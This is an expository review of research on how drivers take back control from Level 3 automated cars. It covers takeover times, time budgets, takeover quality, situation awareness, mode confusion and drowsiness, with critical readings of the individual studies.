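First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a handheld device, and averaged the differences across experiments. Because the researchers in each experiment changed only one thing, these comparisons support causal claims. Most of the comparisons covered only 4 to 17 experiments.

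Second, Zhang and colleagues correlated 18 features of the experiments with all 520 averages. This method used far more data but could mistake the effect of one feature for that of another. Companies, for instance, tend to have more elaborate simulators than universities and to recruit middle-aged drivers rather than students, so a difference due to age could look like one due to equipment.

Their third method was a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of several features at once and allows for some studies producing slower times than others overall. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time *T*:

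ln *T* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + study term + error

Each *x* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Because the model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, each feature multiplies the takeover time by e^*b*. For example, holding a device has *b* = 0.231, which makes takeovers 1.26 times as long.

Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across the 520 group means, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Individual drivers must have varied more than the range suggests, because each value is an average over a group, although Liang and colleagues describe the figures as covering 520 takeovers.

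| Condition | Average difference within experiments | Factor in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget (model: low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | × 1.59 |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | × 1.26 |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | × 1.10 |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | × 1.20 |
| Sound (within experiments: compared with a visual-only request) | −1.41 s | × 0.81 |
| Vibration (within experiments: compared with a visual-only request) | −1.41 s | × 0.84 |
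| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Not included |

The within-experiment figures for traffic, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

Urgency and handheld devices stand out in all three analyses. Handheld devices matter partly because the driver has to put them down. Gold and colleagues had found no significant difference between the tablet and the centre console, but with 28 drivers they could easily have missed one. The pooled result strengthens the case for built-in screens over handheld devices. Zhang and colleagues went further and recommended banning handheld tasks where takeovers can be urgent, which would remove much of what people want from a Level 3 car.

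Drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster when the car issued a request than when it issued none. They were slow to take over when the request was purely visual. Refinements such as indicating the direction of the hazard made almost no difference to speed, though they may help the driver choose what to do. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers would achieve more by preparing and training drivers than by inventing new kinds of alarm.

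Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they were asked to take over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. The overall average of 2.72 seconds is therefore probably shorter than a driver would take to respond to a first real request, or to one that comes months after the last.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Six experiments compared younger with older groups, in one case people of about 20 with people of about 70, and neither these comparisons nor the combined model showed a clear difference. This is surprising because simple reactions slow with age, but older drivers may compensate by being more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks. Körber and colleagues found no difference in an urgent scenario, while Li and colleagues found that when drivers had been reading and were in no hurry, younger ones took 3.61 seconds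 and older ones 4.33. Very few studies have included anyone over 80.

Multiplying the model's factors estimates the mean takeover time for a driver like the one with the tablet. The baseline is 2.15 seconds, for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a visual task, no handheld device and no other road users to consider. Changing to low urgency, a handheld device and traffic gives 2.15 × 1.59 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 5.2 seconds. That is nearly twice the overall average, and because it is a mean, some drivers would take longer.

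Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. A condition that delays the average driver by a second is therefore likely to delay the slowest drivers by more.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the studies used a real car. The averages exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues said their results could not establish a safe time budget.

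A later review of 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving also linked alerts to shorter takeovers, by about 65 per cent, and larger time budgets to longer ones, by 1.8 per cent for each additional second. But it found the opposite of Zhang and colleagues on traffic and urgency. It linked heavier traffic to shorter takeovers, by about 11 per cent for each step from free flow to high volume, and urgent requests to takeovers 37 per cent longer.

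Direct comparisons support Zhang and colleagues on both points. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Gold and colleagues varied only the time budget, and the group with less time responded faster. A regression across studies may mix the effect of traffic or urgency with other differences between them. Heavy traffic may also keep drivers more alert before the request, as the later review suggests, and then give them more to check after it.

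### Ability and motivation

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction, from Summala's review of braking in ordinary driving, between a driver's ability to intervene quickly and her motivation to do so. A driver who sees a crash five seconds ahead responds about as fast as she can, while one approaching an exit can check her mirrors and adjust her seat before taking the wheel. The second driver takes longer because she is using the time sensibly, so her takeover time is a poor guide to how she would do in an emergency.

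Longer time budgets are useful because drivers don't always use up the extra time. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recorded mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues' review. With the longest budget, drivers took on average one second more to respond than with the shortest, but had eleven more seconds left in which to act. Zhang and colleagues therefore argued that a low mean takeover time should not necessarily be a design target, and that engineers should aim for longer-range sensors, or cars that warn one another, so that drivers have enough time.

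The distinction also limits what either kind of experiment can establish. Urgent scenarios come closest to measuring ability, but participants who can see a crash are warned by the sight of it as well as by the takeover request. When the request is caused by worn lane markings or a failing sensor, the driver may see nothing alarming. She may then respond as slowly as someone approaching an exit, although she has much less time. Takeover times from non-urgent scenarios may be the better guide for such requests.

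### The slow end of the range

Safety depends on the drivers who take longest to respond, so the shape of the distribution of takeover times matters as well as its mean. Most times cluster at the fast end, because nobody can respond in zero seconds, while a few are much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), has this shape. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their 520 group averages better than a normal distribution did. Applying it to individual drivers is an assumption, but a reasonable one for illustration.

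Suppose that the mean takeover time is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. A standard deviation of half the mean is within the range that experiments report, although some report much less. The parameters of the lognormal distribution are then

σ² = ln(1 + (SD/mean)²) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223

μ = ln(mean) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

and the share of drivers who take longer than *b* seconds is 1 − Φ((ln *b* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Now suppose that another group, unhurried and holding tablets, has twice the mean and twice the standard deviation.

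| Assumed takeover times | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 3 s, standard deviation 1.5 s | 2% | 0.3% |
| Mean 6 s, standard deviation 3 s | 29% | 9% |

Doubling the mean and the spread multiplies the share of drivers who exceed 10 seconds by about 35. The shape of the curve also makes a large difference. With an ordinary bell curve, the first group would exceed 10 seconds only about 1.5 times in a million, rather than about once in 370.

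These figures include only the time before the driver's first input. If she then needs 5 seconds to change lane, she has to start within 5 seconds to finish within 10. About 9 per cent of the faster group and 56 per cent of the slower group would start too late.

The example also shows how a short budget can make drivers look quicker than they are. If the slower group were tested with a crash 7 seconds away, and the urgency did not speed them up at all, the 29 per cent who took longer than 7 seconds would hit the obstacle. An analysis that left them out would report an average of 4.5 seconds instead of 6. Zhang and colleagues warned of this bias in the studies they combined. Some of the apparent effect of urgency on takeover time may therefore come from excluding the slowest drivers, but motivation probably explains most of it, since few participants in these experiments fail to respond at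 all.

The second row of the table is probably too pessimistic for visible emergencies, where even a relaxed driver takes over faster. Both rows are too optimistic for drivers who have fallen asleep, because the curve is based on alert participants. If a driver exceeds the time budget, the automatic stop may still prevent a crash.

### Budgets that adapt to the driver

If takeover times vary so much, a car might give more time to those who need it. Liang and colleagues found that researchers had recommended fixed budgets anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on whom they tested, in what scenario and by what measure of success. They proposed an adaptive budget instead:

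time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left after the driver's first conscious input, which should be enough to complete the manoeuvre with some to spare. Liang and colleagues averaged the time budgets recommended in ten experiments and found a takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver's first input. They also expect the budget to have an upper limit, because a driver who is called back long before she can see any reason may take the request for a false alarm. They describe this relationship only qualitatively and do not give a value for the limit.

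*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested 57 drivers in a fixed-base simulator at 100 km/h to find the right buffer. Each driver took over nine times, with three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task, and always had 7 seconds to avoid a collision ahead. After each takeover, the drivers rated their performance and the risk, and moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way.

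Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted a time budget of more than 7 seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted the most. Ratings and driving were best when the buffer, the time left after the driver took over, was 5 to 6 seconds. Preferred buffers were fairly stable, with a median of 6.35 seconds among drivers who had taken over quickly and 5.30 seconds among slower ones. From these medians, Liang and colleagues derived a rule in which the car predicts the takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. Measured against drivers' stated preferences, the resulting budgets had an average error 13 per cent smaller than a fixed 7 seconds.

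The design weakens the finding about the best buffer because the researchers did not assign buffers of different lengths. The budget was always 7 seconds, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds meant that the driver had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Those drivers may have done well because they were more skilled or because the traffic was light, and a longer buffer might not make slow responders drive as well. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues did offer drivers buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and the drivers liked 4 seconds best.

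The comparison with the fixed budget is also an easy test to pass. Since drivers mostly wanted more than 7 seconds, a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have matched their preferences about as well, and Liang and colleagues did not report that comparison. The participants never experienced an adaptive budget, as the paper acknowledges. Furthermore, the rule has an awkward step in it. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in all, while one predicted to need 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smoother formula could remove the step, and the experiment supplies one, since the preferred budget rose almost in a straight line with the median takeover time:

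preferred budget ≈ 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

The larger difficulty is that the car can adapt the budget only if it has information about the event early enough to choose when to call the driver. For this reason, Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, limits the approach to planned, low-urgency handovers and leaves sudden obstacles to automatic manoeuvres. When an event is unplanned, Regulation 157 also bars the system from delaying the request for a driver who is expected to respond quickly. The system cannot detect the event sooner for a driver who is expected to respond slowly, but it could slow the car, which gives every driver more time.

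For planned events, the regulation already requires a generous lead time. At a steady 130 km/h, a car takes 14.5 seconds to cover the 524 metres it needs. Under the rule from the simulator, the car would make the request earlier only if it predicted a takeover time of more than about 9 seconds. Few drivers are that slow, and the car would have to recognise them in advance to help them.

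## Takeover quality and situation awareness

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly a driver controls the car after taking over. It can be poor after a fast takeover because the driver's hands return to the wheel before she understands the traffic. A driver who steers two seconds after a takeover request is within almost any time budget, but she may steer into the path of a car she has not seen. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* describes an early example, a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson. Drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving, which the review attributes to reduced situation awareness.

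### Regaining situation awareness

*Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British report on takeover requests, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. At the crash scene, the driver with the tablet must see the police officer and the lorry in the next lane, realise that everyone is leaving at the exit, and foresee that the lorry will soon fill the gap she wants.

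Each level of situation awareness depends on the one before, and projection takes more than a glance. A glance in the mirror shows a driver where another car is, but she needs a longer look, or a second one, to judge how fast it is approaching. A car 60 m behind and travelling 50 km/h faster will be alongside in just over four seconds. A driver who grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds and steers a second later may have had time for only one glance.

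A driver's feeling that she is ready to take over is weak evidence that she is, because she may be unaware of how much she has missed. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator experiment in which participants covered about six kilometres in automated and manual modes and rated their own situation awareness. With automation, they overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond, and they recognised hazards more slowly than when driving manually.

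### What counts as a good takeover

In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from 2009 to January 2020 that measured both the timing and the quality of Level 3 takeovers. They reviewed methods, so they did not pool the papers' results. They sorted the quality measures into five groups: safety margins, speed and acceleration, position in the lane, steering, and braking. The table covers the most common kinds of quality measure, along with mirror checks, which Cao and colleagues grouped with the timing measures.

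| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The lowest value reached by the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed | Traffic beside and behind, including cars that must brake for an unnecessary stop |
| Peak acceleration | The hardest braking, speeding up or swerving | Whether the hazard called for it |
| Lane deviation | How much the car's position in the lane varies | A steady course too close to the line |
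| Mirror checks | Whether, when and for how long the driver looks | Whether she takes in what is there |
| Crashes | Collisions during the takeover | Near misses, and dangers the scenario did not include |

Lane deviation, usually calculated as the standard deviation of the car's lateral position, was the most common of these measures, appearing in 19 papers. It suits takeovers in which the driver only has to stay in lane, because any deliberate lane change increases it. Minimum time to collision appeared in 17 papers and crash counts in only seven.

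Peak acceleration is hard to interpret without knowing how late the driver was. Suppose she starts braking *t* seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. She has *vt* metres left, so to stop in time she must brake at an average of at least

*a* = *v*²/(2*vt*) = *v*/(2*t*)

At 120 km/h, stopping before a stationary obstacle requires a constant deceleration of 3.3 m/s² if the driver starts braking with five seconds left before impact at that speed, 5.6 m/s² with three seconds left, and 8.3 m/s² with two, which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry tarmac. Even a skilled driver must brake hard if she starts late. A driver who brakes equally hard with five seconds left has probably misjudged the situation and may surprise the driver behind.

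Researchers also calculate these measures differently. Cao and colleagues found inconsistent definitions of time to collision, lane deviation and steering reversals. The threshold for the first steering input, which marks the end of takeover time in many experiments, ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees of wheel movement. The same takeover might therefore be rated as quicker or smoother in one laboratory than in another.

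Crashes are the most relevant measure of takeover quality, but few experiments report them. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 papers published between 2015 and 2020. Only eight gave crash figures, and four of those recorded no crashes. In the other four, the rate ranged from zero to 60 per cent, depending on the time budget, the task and where drivers had been looking. Because researchers choose how difficult to make the scenario, these rates are a poor guide to how often people would crash on the road.

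Soares and colleagues also ran a meta-analysis of 150 average takeover times from these papers. They sorted the averages into four clusters by features such as the simulator, the driver's task, the time budget and the rank of the journal, then compared takeover times and crash rates.

| Cluster | Averages | Mean takeover time | Mean crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high-fidelity simulators, usually with a compulsory task | 47 | 2.54 s | 15.4% |
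| Mostly high-fidelity simulators, more often without a task | 57 | 2.64 s | 1.7% |
| Mostly low-fidelity simulators, often with no task and no takeover request | 15 | 1.55 s | 0% |
| Mostly medium-fidelity simulators with longer time budgets | 31 | 3.18 s | Not reported |

The first two clusters had almost the same takeover time, but drivers in the first crashed about nine times as often as those in the second. This is evidence against judging safety by takeover time. Soares and colleagues linked the difference to the tasks, which were compulsory for 70 per cent of the first cluster and 51 per cent of the second.

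However, crash rates were available for only 22 of the 150 averages: ten in the first cluster, eight in the second and four in the third. The analysis also included journal rank, so the clusters partly reflect where researchers published. Nearly all of the first cluster came from journals in the top quarter of the rankings, and most of the second came from the next quarter. The analysis therefore cannot show how much of the difference in crashes the tasks caused.

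### Late to steer, slow to settle

Automation can make a driver respond later and more harshly, even if she has been watching the road. *Engaging with highly automated driving* (Louw, Merat and Jamson, 2015) tested 16 drivers aged 19 to 26 in a desktop simulator at 67 mph. For one minute they drove manually, watched the road while the car drove itself, or read aloud from an iPad while it did so. The car in front then changed lane, revealing a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead, and a beep signalled that the automation had switched off. In some trials the drivers could pass on either side, while in others the vehicle's colour determined which lane to take.

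Drivers started steering later after automation than in manual driving, whether they had been watching or reading. They also swerved harder, with higher peak sideways acceleration. Nobody hit the vehicle, and drivers chose the correct lane in at least 98 per cent of the trials with a colour rule, so they could still make a simple decision under pressure.

Louw and colleagues concluded that automation had slowed drivers in identifying the hazard and that physical control of the car mattered most. They inferred the slower identification from late steering, but drivers could equally have steered late because they needed time to put their hands back on the wheel. The second conclusion depends partly on finding no significant difference in sideways acceleration between watching and reading, but 16 drivers are too few to rule out a difference. The trials also repeated the same hazard, so even drivers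 who were reading knew what to expect, and reading could well matter more in a real takeover.

A driver may need much longer to control the car steadily than to make her first input. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers aged 28 to 67 in a simulator at 70 mph. The automation switched off after every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. In both cases, the participant then drove manually for about a minute before the automation resumed.

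On both drives, participants took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, more than twelve times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. A car at 70 mph travels 1.1 to 1.25 km in 35 to 40 seconds. The wandering was not necessarily dangerous, since the standard deviation of lane position averaged 0.27 m over the first manual section of the fixed-interval drive, which is small compared with the width of a motorway lane. But a driver who is still stabilising the car has less margin if she has to change lane straight away.

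After about the first ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily on the drive with fixed intervals. They also looked at the centre of the road more consistently, whereas on the other drive their gaze kept shifting for about 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers resume control better when they expect to. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of expectation from that of attention, because on the other drive, drivers received control only when they had just been looking away.

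A time budget that ends once the driver has avoided the obstacle would leave out most of this settling period. The finding therefore strengthens the case for the gradual transfer of control that several governments requested in 2026.

### Eyes, hands and mental load

Non-driving tasks can impair a takeover by occupying the driver's eyes, hands or mind. A driver who has been watching a film has not been following the traffic, so she has to assess it after the request. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a tablet delays the driver's first input. This delay leaves less time for the manoeuvre. A difficult telephone conversation leaves her eyes and hands free, but she may still be working out an answer when she should be judging a gap in the traffic.

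Most tasks combine these demands. Soares and colleagues review an experiment by Wandtner and colleagues in which drivers braked later and felt less safe as the task changed from none to listening and speaking, then to reading and speaking, then to tasks that needed both eyes and hands. In another experiment in the review, Zeeb and colleagues classified drivers by how they looked at the road during automation. Drivers with the riskiest gaze patterns crashed in 45.0 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for those with the safest. Participants chose where to look, however, so part of that gap may reflect other traits of drivers who rarely look up.

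The findings on safety margins conflict. Two research groups found that tasks reduced the minimum time to collision, Gold and colleagues found that certain tasks increased it, and Feldhütter and colleagues found no relevant difference. Age may be one reason. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, tasks worsened older drivers' takeovers, especially when the tasks were complex, but not those of younger drivers.

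These results are compatible if a task both distracts the driver and keeps her alert. After a long, dull stretch, the alertness could outweigh the distraction, but after a few minutes there is little boredom for the task to relieve. Most experiments also made the task compulsory, and some rewarded participants for concentrating on it. A real driver can put her tablet down when traffic gets heavier, so compulsory tasks may look more harmful than chosen ones, although a gripping film or an urgent message could be just as hard to leave.

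Where the takeover happens also matters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, tested 18 drivers in a simulator on motorway and urban roads. Each driver took over during three tasks: listening to music, watching a video, and reading news and summarising it aloud. On urban roads, drivers responded more slowly, spread their gaze more widely and reported a higher workload. After summarising news, they were slower to look back at the road and rated their situation awareness lower.

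Liu and colleagues described summarising news as causing the longest delays, but this held only on the motorway. In town, drivers responded most slowly after the video and slightly faster after the news. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because excluding invalid data left only 12 or 13 drivers for each comparison. The paper expresses them as Cohen's *d*<sub>z</sub>, the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across drivers. A rough significance test multiplies *d*<sub>z</sub> by the square root of the number of drivers:

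- Urban compared with motorway roads: 0.683 × √12 ≈ 2.37
- Reading compared with listening to music: 0.501 × √12 ≈ 1.74

With 12 drivers, the usual significance threshold is 2.20, and only the difference between roads exceeds it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the view that urban takeovers start later and demand more of the driver. It does not show whether drivers then drive worse, because Liu and colleagues did not measure steering, braking or lane position. Regulation 157 does not allow Level 3 systems on streets with pedestrians, so the result matters most for systems for which manufacturers may seek approval under the broader rules.

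### Situation awareness and spare capacity

A driver may know exactly what is happening around her and still struggle to deal with it. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, therefore distinguished situation awareness from spare capacity, which is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task:

spare capacity = task capability − task demand

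A driver who takes over on an empty road has plenty of spare capacity. If the lane ahead is blocked and there are cars on both sides, she has much less, even if she has seen every car.

Liang and colleagues analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in an experiment with the same design as the one behind the adaptive time budgets. They trained machine-learning models to predict ten outcomes from driver characteristics such as age, experience, driving style and trust in the system. They then added measures of situation awareness or spare capacity from questionnaires and eye-tracking, and recorded how much the prediction error fell.

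| Outcome | Fall in error with situation awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Perceived risk | 13% | 26% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16% | 37% |
| Largest steering angle | 3% (not significant) | 10% |
| Peak acceleration | 1% (not significant) | 14% |
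| Peak braking | 3% (not significant) | 13% |
| Minimum time to collision | None | 3% (not significant) |

The tenth outcome, whether drivers felt they had enough time, depended mainly on the drivers' characteristics. Situation awareness better predicted near-reflex responses, such as looking up and pressing the button. Spare capacity better predicted takeover time and how smoothly people drove, and drivers with less of it tended to steer, accelerate and brake more sharply. Adding situation awareness to models that already included spare capacity did not significantly improve their predictions of these outcomes.

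If this distinction holds, a better alarm may make a driver look at the road sooner without making her manoeuvre any smoother. To improve the manoeuvre, the system would have to make the task easier, for example by slowing the car before the handover or issuing the takeover request before surrounding traffic leaves her little room.

Drivers rated their capability and the task's demands after each takeover, so someone who had just swerved badly might have rated her capability low as a result. This could especially distort the link with satisfaction, because drivers were partly judging the same performance in both ratings. To measure situation awareness, the questionnaire asked drivers how alert they had been and how well they understood the situation, rather than testing what they knew about the cars around them. Given drivers' overconfidence in the Macquarie experiment, situation awareness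 may have predicted little because these ratings measured it poorly.

Neither measure significantly improved predictions of minimum time to collision, the only direct indicator of safety margin among the ten outcomes. The result is therefore stronger for comfort and smoothness than for crash risk.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that mirror checks indicate a good takeover. Drivers who checked their side mirrors more often and for longer tended to steer and accelerate more sharply, while those who checked only briefly were more satisfied with their performance. Frequent checking may mean that the driver is finding the situation difficult, and a calm driver may simply not have looked.

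### Differences between drivers

Some people may have trouble with takeovers even when ordinary tests reveal no problem. A study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* compared ice hockey players who had a history of concussions or repeated blows to the head with people of about the same age who did not play high-contact sports. The players took over successfully 81 per cent of the time and the comparison group 93 per cent, according to Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026). The players were also slower to take over and maintained control for less time afterwards.

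They did no worse on cognitive tests and reported no more mental stress, but they had more difficulty answering questions about the situation after a takeover. Chao Shi, one of the researchers, said they were less likely to expect what would happen in the next few seconds. This suggests a weakness in projection, the last of the three levels of situation awareness, which a general cognitive test could miss.

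Each group had only 17 people, according to the Austrian news site krone.at. Since 81 per cent of 17 is not a whole number, the percentages must count takeovers rather than people. If every player made the same number of attempts, two players who failed every time would account for nearly all of the 12-point gap. The groups may also have differed in ways other than head injuries, such as driving experience. The study justifies testing more people, but not keeping former hockey players out of Level 3 cars.

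### Mode confusion

A driver needs to know what the car is doing as well as what the traffic is doing. A driver with mode confusion is wrong about whether she or the car is driving. The more dangerous error is to believe the car is in control when it is not. Under Regulation 157, taking hold of the wheel can be enough to end a takeover request, so a driver may silence the alarm, assume the problem has passed and go back to her tablet, leaving nobody driving. A car drifting sideways at half a metre a second crosses a line 90 cm away in less than two seconds.

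The opposite error is to believe that one has taken over when the car is still driving. A driver might brake without holding the wheel and assume that she has full control, but under the regulation this does not end the takeover request. This error is usually less dangerous because the system keeps driving and the warning continues, though she may be confused when the car does not respond as she expects.

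Drivers may confuse the modes in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, because the two may feel the same from the driver's seat although only Level 3 lets the driver look away. A clear display helps, such as the separate indicator that Regulation 157 requires. By contrast, the simulator that Merat and colleagues used in 2014 showed the letters "ACC/LKS" on a small panel below the speedometer. A display cannot help if the system fails without detecting the failure, because it will still show the automation as active.

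Experiments may understate how often takeovers fail because they exclude some of the failures. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of their 513 takeovers because the participant had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that enabled manual control. Participants who forgot the button were trying to drive a car that was not yet accepting their input. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how well people drive after a successful handover, but on the road, forgetting the button would count as a failed handover.

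Mode confusion can also make good situation awareness useless. A driver may see a stationary lorry ahead, understand that it is blocking her lane and correctly predict that she will hit it unless the car slows down. If she wrongly believes that the automated system is driving, she may wait for it to brake.

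## Staying awake while the car drives

Most takeover experiments involve drivers who are awake and reasonably rested. But on a long motorway journey in a Level 3 car, a driver who slept badly may nod off within half an hour. The takeover request then has to wake her before she can reach for the controls.

### Sleepiness, passive fatigue and distraction

Sleepiness, passive fatigue and distraction need different remedies. Sleepiness is the pressure to sleep, which increases at night and the longer a person is awake. Passive fatigue is a loss of alertness caused by having too little to do, so it can affect a driver who slept well. A distracted driver may be wide awake but is focused on something other than the road.

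| State | Cause | How researchers measure it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness | Too little sleep, a long time awake, or the time of day | Self-ratings, eyelid closure, brain recordings | Sleep |
| Passive fatigue | Too little to do | The same measures, taken in rested drivers | A more demanding activity |
| Distraction | Attention to something else | Direction of gaze, time spent on the task | Stopping the task |
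| Sleep | Sleepiness, helped by quiet and stillness | Brain recordings | Waking, followed by a groggy period |

Drivers usually rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy, with great effort to keep awake). Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues, in *Highly automated driving*, cite a simulator study in which the probability of incidents and accidents rose steeply once drivers rated themselves above 7. However, asking drowsy drivers for a rating may rouse them. Cameras avoid this by recording PERCLOS, the proportion of time the driver's eyes are closed. Trained observers can also rate a video of the driver's face for slow blinks, yawns and a fixed stare.

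An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a recording of the brain's electrical activity, made with electrodes on the scalp. Fast beta waves are typical of an alert person, and slower theta and delta waves are typical of a person falling asleep. An expert divides the recording into 30-second pieces and assigns each one a stage: awake, N1 (light sleep), N2 (stable sleep), N3 (deep sleep) or REM (the stage with the most vivid dreams). Researchers use these stages to confirm that a driver with closed eyes was asleep.

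None of these measures distinguishes sleepiness from passive fatigue, since both make the eyelids droop. Researchers have to separate them through study design, for instance by testing rested drivers in the daytime. Weinbeer and colleagues also found no consensus on how sleepiness, drowsiness and fatigue differ.

### Why automation brings on sleepiness

The psychologists Desmond and Hancock (2001) introduced the idea of passive fatigue, which they distinguished from active fatigue. Active fatigue comes from continuous demands, such as hours of steering in heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from long periods of monitoring with little or nothing to do, during which people gradually disengage and put in less effort. Automation replaces the causes of active fatigue with those of passive fatigue. The monotony removes the activity that was holding off sleep, though it does not itself create a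 need for sleep. Automation should therefore make even rested drivers less alert, and drivers who are short of sleep drowsy sooner.

*Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) reports both effects in a simulator experiment with 60 drivers. *Tiredness and level 3*, a report from the German insurers' accident research unit (UDV), describes the experiment in detail. Half the drivers had slept about five hours and came in the evening, while the other half had slept nearly eight and came in the daytime. In each half, 15 people used a Level 3 system and 15 drove manually. None had a phone or other task, and those with automation knew they did not have to monitor it constantly. For one minute in every five, trained observers watched each driver's face through an infrared camera and rated tiredness from 0 to 8.

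| Drivers | Time until half were at least moderately tired |
|---|---|
| Short of sleep, automated | About 20 minutes |
| Short of sleep, manual | About 40 minutes |
| Rested, automated | About 35 minutes |
| Rested, manual | Not reached in about an hour |

Automation halved the time for drivers who were short of sleep. After about an hour of automated driving, rested drivers looked about as tired as those who had slept for five hours. Some drivers using automation closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

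The ratings may overstate the effect somewhat. One sign of alertness on the scale is holding the wheel at "10 to 2", which a driver using automation has no reason to do. The observers also triggered the takeover requests, so they presumably knew who was using automation. But the threshold in the table depends mainly on eye signs, such as lids closed for half a second to a second, and hand position is unlikely to explain a difference of twenty minutes.

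The effect seems smaller on real roads, at least at Level 2. *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* compared manual and Level 2 driving among 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway. Driving at night after too little sleep made them much sleepier, while automation had only a slight effect. But the drivers had to supervise the system, which may have helped keep them awake.

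Weinbeer and colleagues came closer to Level 3 with a Wizard-of-Oz study on a German motorway. The participant sat on the left of a right-hand-drive Audi, at a dummy steering wheel and pedals. Of 30 participants, all Audi employees, 77 per cent at some point closed their eyes for a second or two or showed similar signs. After 42 minutes on average, 63 per cent reached the highest level on the drowsiness scale, with eye closures of four seconds or more and signs of falling asleep. The researchers were trying to make people drowsy, so they banned caffeine and phones and played relaxing music. The result shows that real traffic does not reliably keep people awake, but not how often drivers would doze in their own cars.

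### Quick responses from tired drivers

In the experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues, the takeover request came as heavy rain began, and the car in front braked from 120 to 80 km/h five seconds later. UDV reports how long it took until 90 per cent of the drivers with automation had completed each step:

- looking at the road: 1 second
- hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals: 3 to 4 seconds
- switching the system off: 6 to 7 seconds
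- checking the mirror and the speedometer: 12 to 15 seconds

Drivers who had been using automation checked the mirror and speedometer up to six seconds later than those who had been driving manually. UDV treats these checks as signs that drivers had understood the situation, although a glance is only indirect evidence of that. Once in control, drivers with automation coped with the braking car about as well as the manual drivers, but they were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake.

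UDV concluded that 12 to 15 seconds' warning was enough for most tired drivers, but Regulation 157 allows the car to begin an automatic stop after ten seconds.

Weinbeer and colleagues did not find that drowsiness slowed drivers' responses to takeover requests. Nine participants received requests when alert, when drowsy and when extremely drowsy. They put their hands on the wheel after an average of 1.74 seconds when alert and 1.49 seconds in both drowsy states, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a simulator study they review, drowsiness affected only how hard drivers accelerated sideways, not their response time, braking or minimum time to collision.

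A strong alarm may explain these results. It can rouse a drowsy driver for a moment, and grasping the wheel takes little thought. If so, tired drivers should make the first movements quickly but be slow at anything that requires understanding. The times in the UDV report fit this pattern. Drivers looked at the road within a second but checked the speedometer more than ten seconds later.

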